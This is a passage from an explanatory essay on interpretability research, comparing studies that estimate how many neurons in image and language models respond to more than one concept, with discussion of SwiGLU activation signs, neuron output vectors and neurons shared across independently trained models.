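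The router's sorting is not an error if the goal is to learn what the neuron does inside its own network, because texts that never reach a neuron can't be among its prototypes. But the result describes the router and the neuron together, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the result for a neuron that receives every token in an ordinary model.

### What each study counted

The main figures answer different questions, as the table shows.

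| Study | Units | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Rosa and colleagues | Channels of an image classifier | Neurons with unrelated labels at any level of activation | About 85% |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Outputs of a block in an image model | Units that split into two or more clusters of causes | 88% |
| Cammarata | Poles of hidden neurons in a language model | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
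| Tigges and colleagues | Hidden neurons in a language model | Neurons with one mode, or one that dominates | The majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Contributions of neurons in a language model | Cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

The second and third rows differ most in the kind of unit studied. Each transformer block has a wide middle layer of hidden neurons and a narrower output. In DINOv2-B/14, each of the 768 outputs is a weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden neurons. Bağcı and colleagues split the outputs, while Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied hidden neurons.

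An output can respond to several unrelated concepts even if each hidden neuron detects only one. Suppose one hidden neuron detects only dogs, another only violins and a third only oceans. An output with a large positive weight on all three responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Bağcı and colleagues use this kind of mixture to explain their method. DUNE would separate the three concepts because a different hidden neuron drives the output in each case. DUNE's 88% is therefore compatible with a layer in which every hidden neuron needs only one prototype. A proper comparison of the two studies would require running the same clustering on DINOv2's hidden neurons.

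This can't explain away all the evidence from images. Like hidden neurons, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 and the channels that O'Mahony and colleagues split each pass through their own nonlinearity, a ReLU.

### The sign of the activation

A ReLU neuron never goes below zero, so its strongest responses are all positive. Many newer language models use a different kind of neuron, called SwiGLU, whose activation can be strongly negative:

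activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and "up" are two separate weighted sums of the same inputs. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never lower than about −0.28. If the gate is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when up is 2 and about −7.9 when up is −2. If the gate is −1 and up is −2, the two negatives multiply to give a weak positive activation of about 0.5.

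A top-activating set contains only the highest values, so it can miss half of what such a neuron does. The neuron that promotes the word "John" is an extreme case. Shone and Dunlap found that its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the texts about the password cracker and the Gospel are at the bottom of the ranking. Clustering the top of the ranking would produce prototypes from texts on which the gate was closed. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd, so a search for prototypes should cover both ends.

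Cammarata's estimate also counts a neuron's two poles separately, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons need just one prototype. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even these neurons need two prototypes if they respond strongly to one thing with a positive activation and to another with a negative one.

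### One job with several clusters

A neuron with several clusters can also fit the description "one main job, often with small related offshoots". In DUNE's main experiment, any dense group that made up at least 0.25% of a neuron's patches counted as a cluster. Suppose 97% of a neuron's patches show ships and three other groups, of 1% each, show harbours, lighthouses and steam engines. If the groups are well separated, DUNE finds four clusters, but Cammarata would probably say the neuron has one job.

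Tigges and colleagues give more weight to modes that matter more to the model. They describe a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. It has at least two modes, but the weighted count may be only one. A summary of what the neuron mostly does could omit tornadoes, while someone checking whether a neuron ever responds to something dangerous would want the full list of modes.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining variety by what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each building on something it already detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Clustering the trained neuron's snippets might well produce three groups with no visible connection, but someone who had followed the neuron through training would see how each developed from the one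 before.

This history can't be recovered from top-activating patches, and it counts against the idea that the network packs unrelated things together at random. But a shared history is a lenient test of whether a neuron has a single function. If each new response only has to be related to the previous one, a long enough chain can join almost any two things, and "iy" and "do it yourself" are already far apart. To predict when the neuron will fire, a reader needs to know all three responses, whether or not they share an origin.

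The two sides disagree less about the number of clusters than it seems from the headline figures. Cammarata mainly claims that the things sharing a neuron are seldom arbitrary. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. DUNE's 88% and Gupta and Kumar's two or three clusters don't contradict this, because neither method tests whether a neuron's clusters are related.

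### Never two concepts at once

The lowest figure comes from looking at what neurons add to the model's running list of numbers instead of what makes them fire. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron has one fixed output vector:

contribution = activation × output vector

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. If the activation is 3 on one text and 6 on another, the second contribution is twice as large and points in the same direction. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and found that a single contribution contained two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

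The number of concepts in the output and the number of clusters among the inputs can vary independently, so this result does not imply that only 1% of neurons are polysemantic.

| | The output vector carries one concept | The output vector mixes two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **One kind of input** | One prototype, one concept added | One prototype, two concepts added at once |
| **Two kinds of input** | Two prototypes, the same concept added for both | Two prototypes, two concepts added at once |

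Shone and Dunlap's result means that few neurons fall in the right-hand column, but it doesn't show how the rest divide between the two rows on the left. The "John" neuron belongs in the bottom left, since texts about password cracking and about the Gospels would form two clusters while the neuron adds "John" in both. The same word can be the right output in unrelated contexts, so it isn't odd for a network to use one neuron for both.

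Because its activation can be positive or negative, a neuron might also add its vector when it detects one thing and subtract it when it detects another. If the vector and its opposite represent different concepts, the neuron has two prototypes and two outputs, but it never adds both at once.

A description of a neuron's output can therefore show why two clusters share the neuron, and it is shorter than a list of inputs. But it can't replace the list, because someone who knows only that a neuron promotes "John" can't tell whether it will fire on a text about John F. Kennedy.

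### Neurons that recur in other models

An average over all of a model's neurons may hide two different populations. Dravid and colleagues looked for Rosetta Neurons, which respond alike in independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through two language models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart. For images, they matched neurons in image generators with neurons in models such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

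The number of matches follows a power law:

shared neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both text and images. The largest language model had about 2 million neurons, 50 times as many as the smallest, which had about 40,000. Over that range, these exponents imply that the number of shared neurons grows 7-fold to 15-fold, so their share of all neurons falls to between about a seventh and a third of its initial value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, which rules out the matching procedure as the cause.

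Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. For images, Dravid and colleagues took five sets of 100 shared neurons from OpenCLIP models of each size, and five matched sets of other neurons. GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron was monosemantic from its top 20 images. The percentage judged monosemantic rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the others. The exact percentages depend on the instructions to the judge, but the widening gap is more trustworthy because the same judge rated both groups.

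For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output vector points towards each token in the vocabulary, then used excess kurtosis to measure how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. Excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons in the Pythia models and stayed near zero for the others. This is weaker evidence about prototypes, partly because the measure ignores the neuron's inputs. It also can't reliably tell one concept from two, because both give very large values. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a vector that points towards a single token has a kurtosis of about 50,000, and one that points equally towards two unrelated tokens and ignores the rest has about 25,000.

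Dravid and colleagues used a shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that activates on JavaScript, but has no match in the other model, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly. Both neurons were hand-picked, so the contrast illustrates the trend but doesn't show how strong it is.

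Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a network that has more features than neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that importance falls off as a power of rank:

importance of feature r ∝ 1 / r^β, with β greater than 1

The network's capacity to give features clean neurons is limited and grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Making a muddled feature clearer helps much more than improving one that is already clear. The best use of this capacity is to give clean neurons to the most important features, up to a cut-off that grows as N^(1/β), and leave the rest mixed. With β = 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to get twice as many clean features. The features inside the cut-off also become cleaner as the network grows, which matches the measurements.

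This account assumes superposition, which Cammarata rejects. Cammarata's view could also explain part of the result. If larger networks replace a general car neuron with many specific ones, two networks might divide cars up differently. The fraction of shared neurons would then shrink even if each neuron had one clear meaning. This would not explain why GPT-5.4 judged fewer of the unshared neurons monosemantic as the models grew, unless their narrower themes were also harder to recognise.

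Neurons that a single prototype describes well are more likely to appear in several models. A survey that selects only neurons that do will therefore find fewer that need a second prototype than a survey that samples neurons at random.
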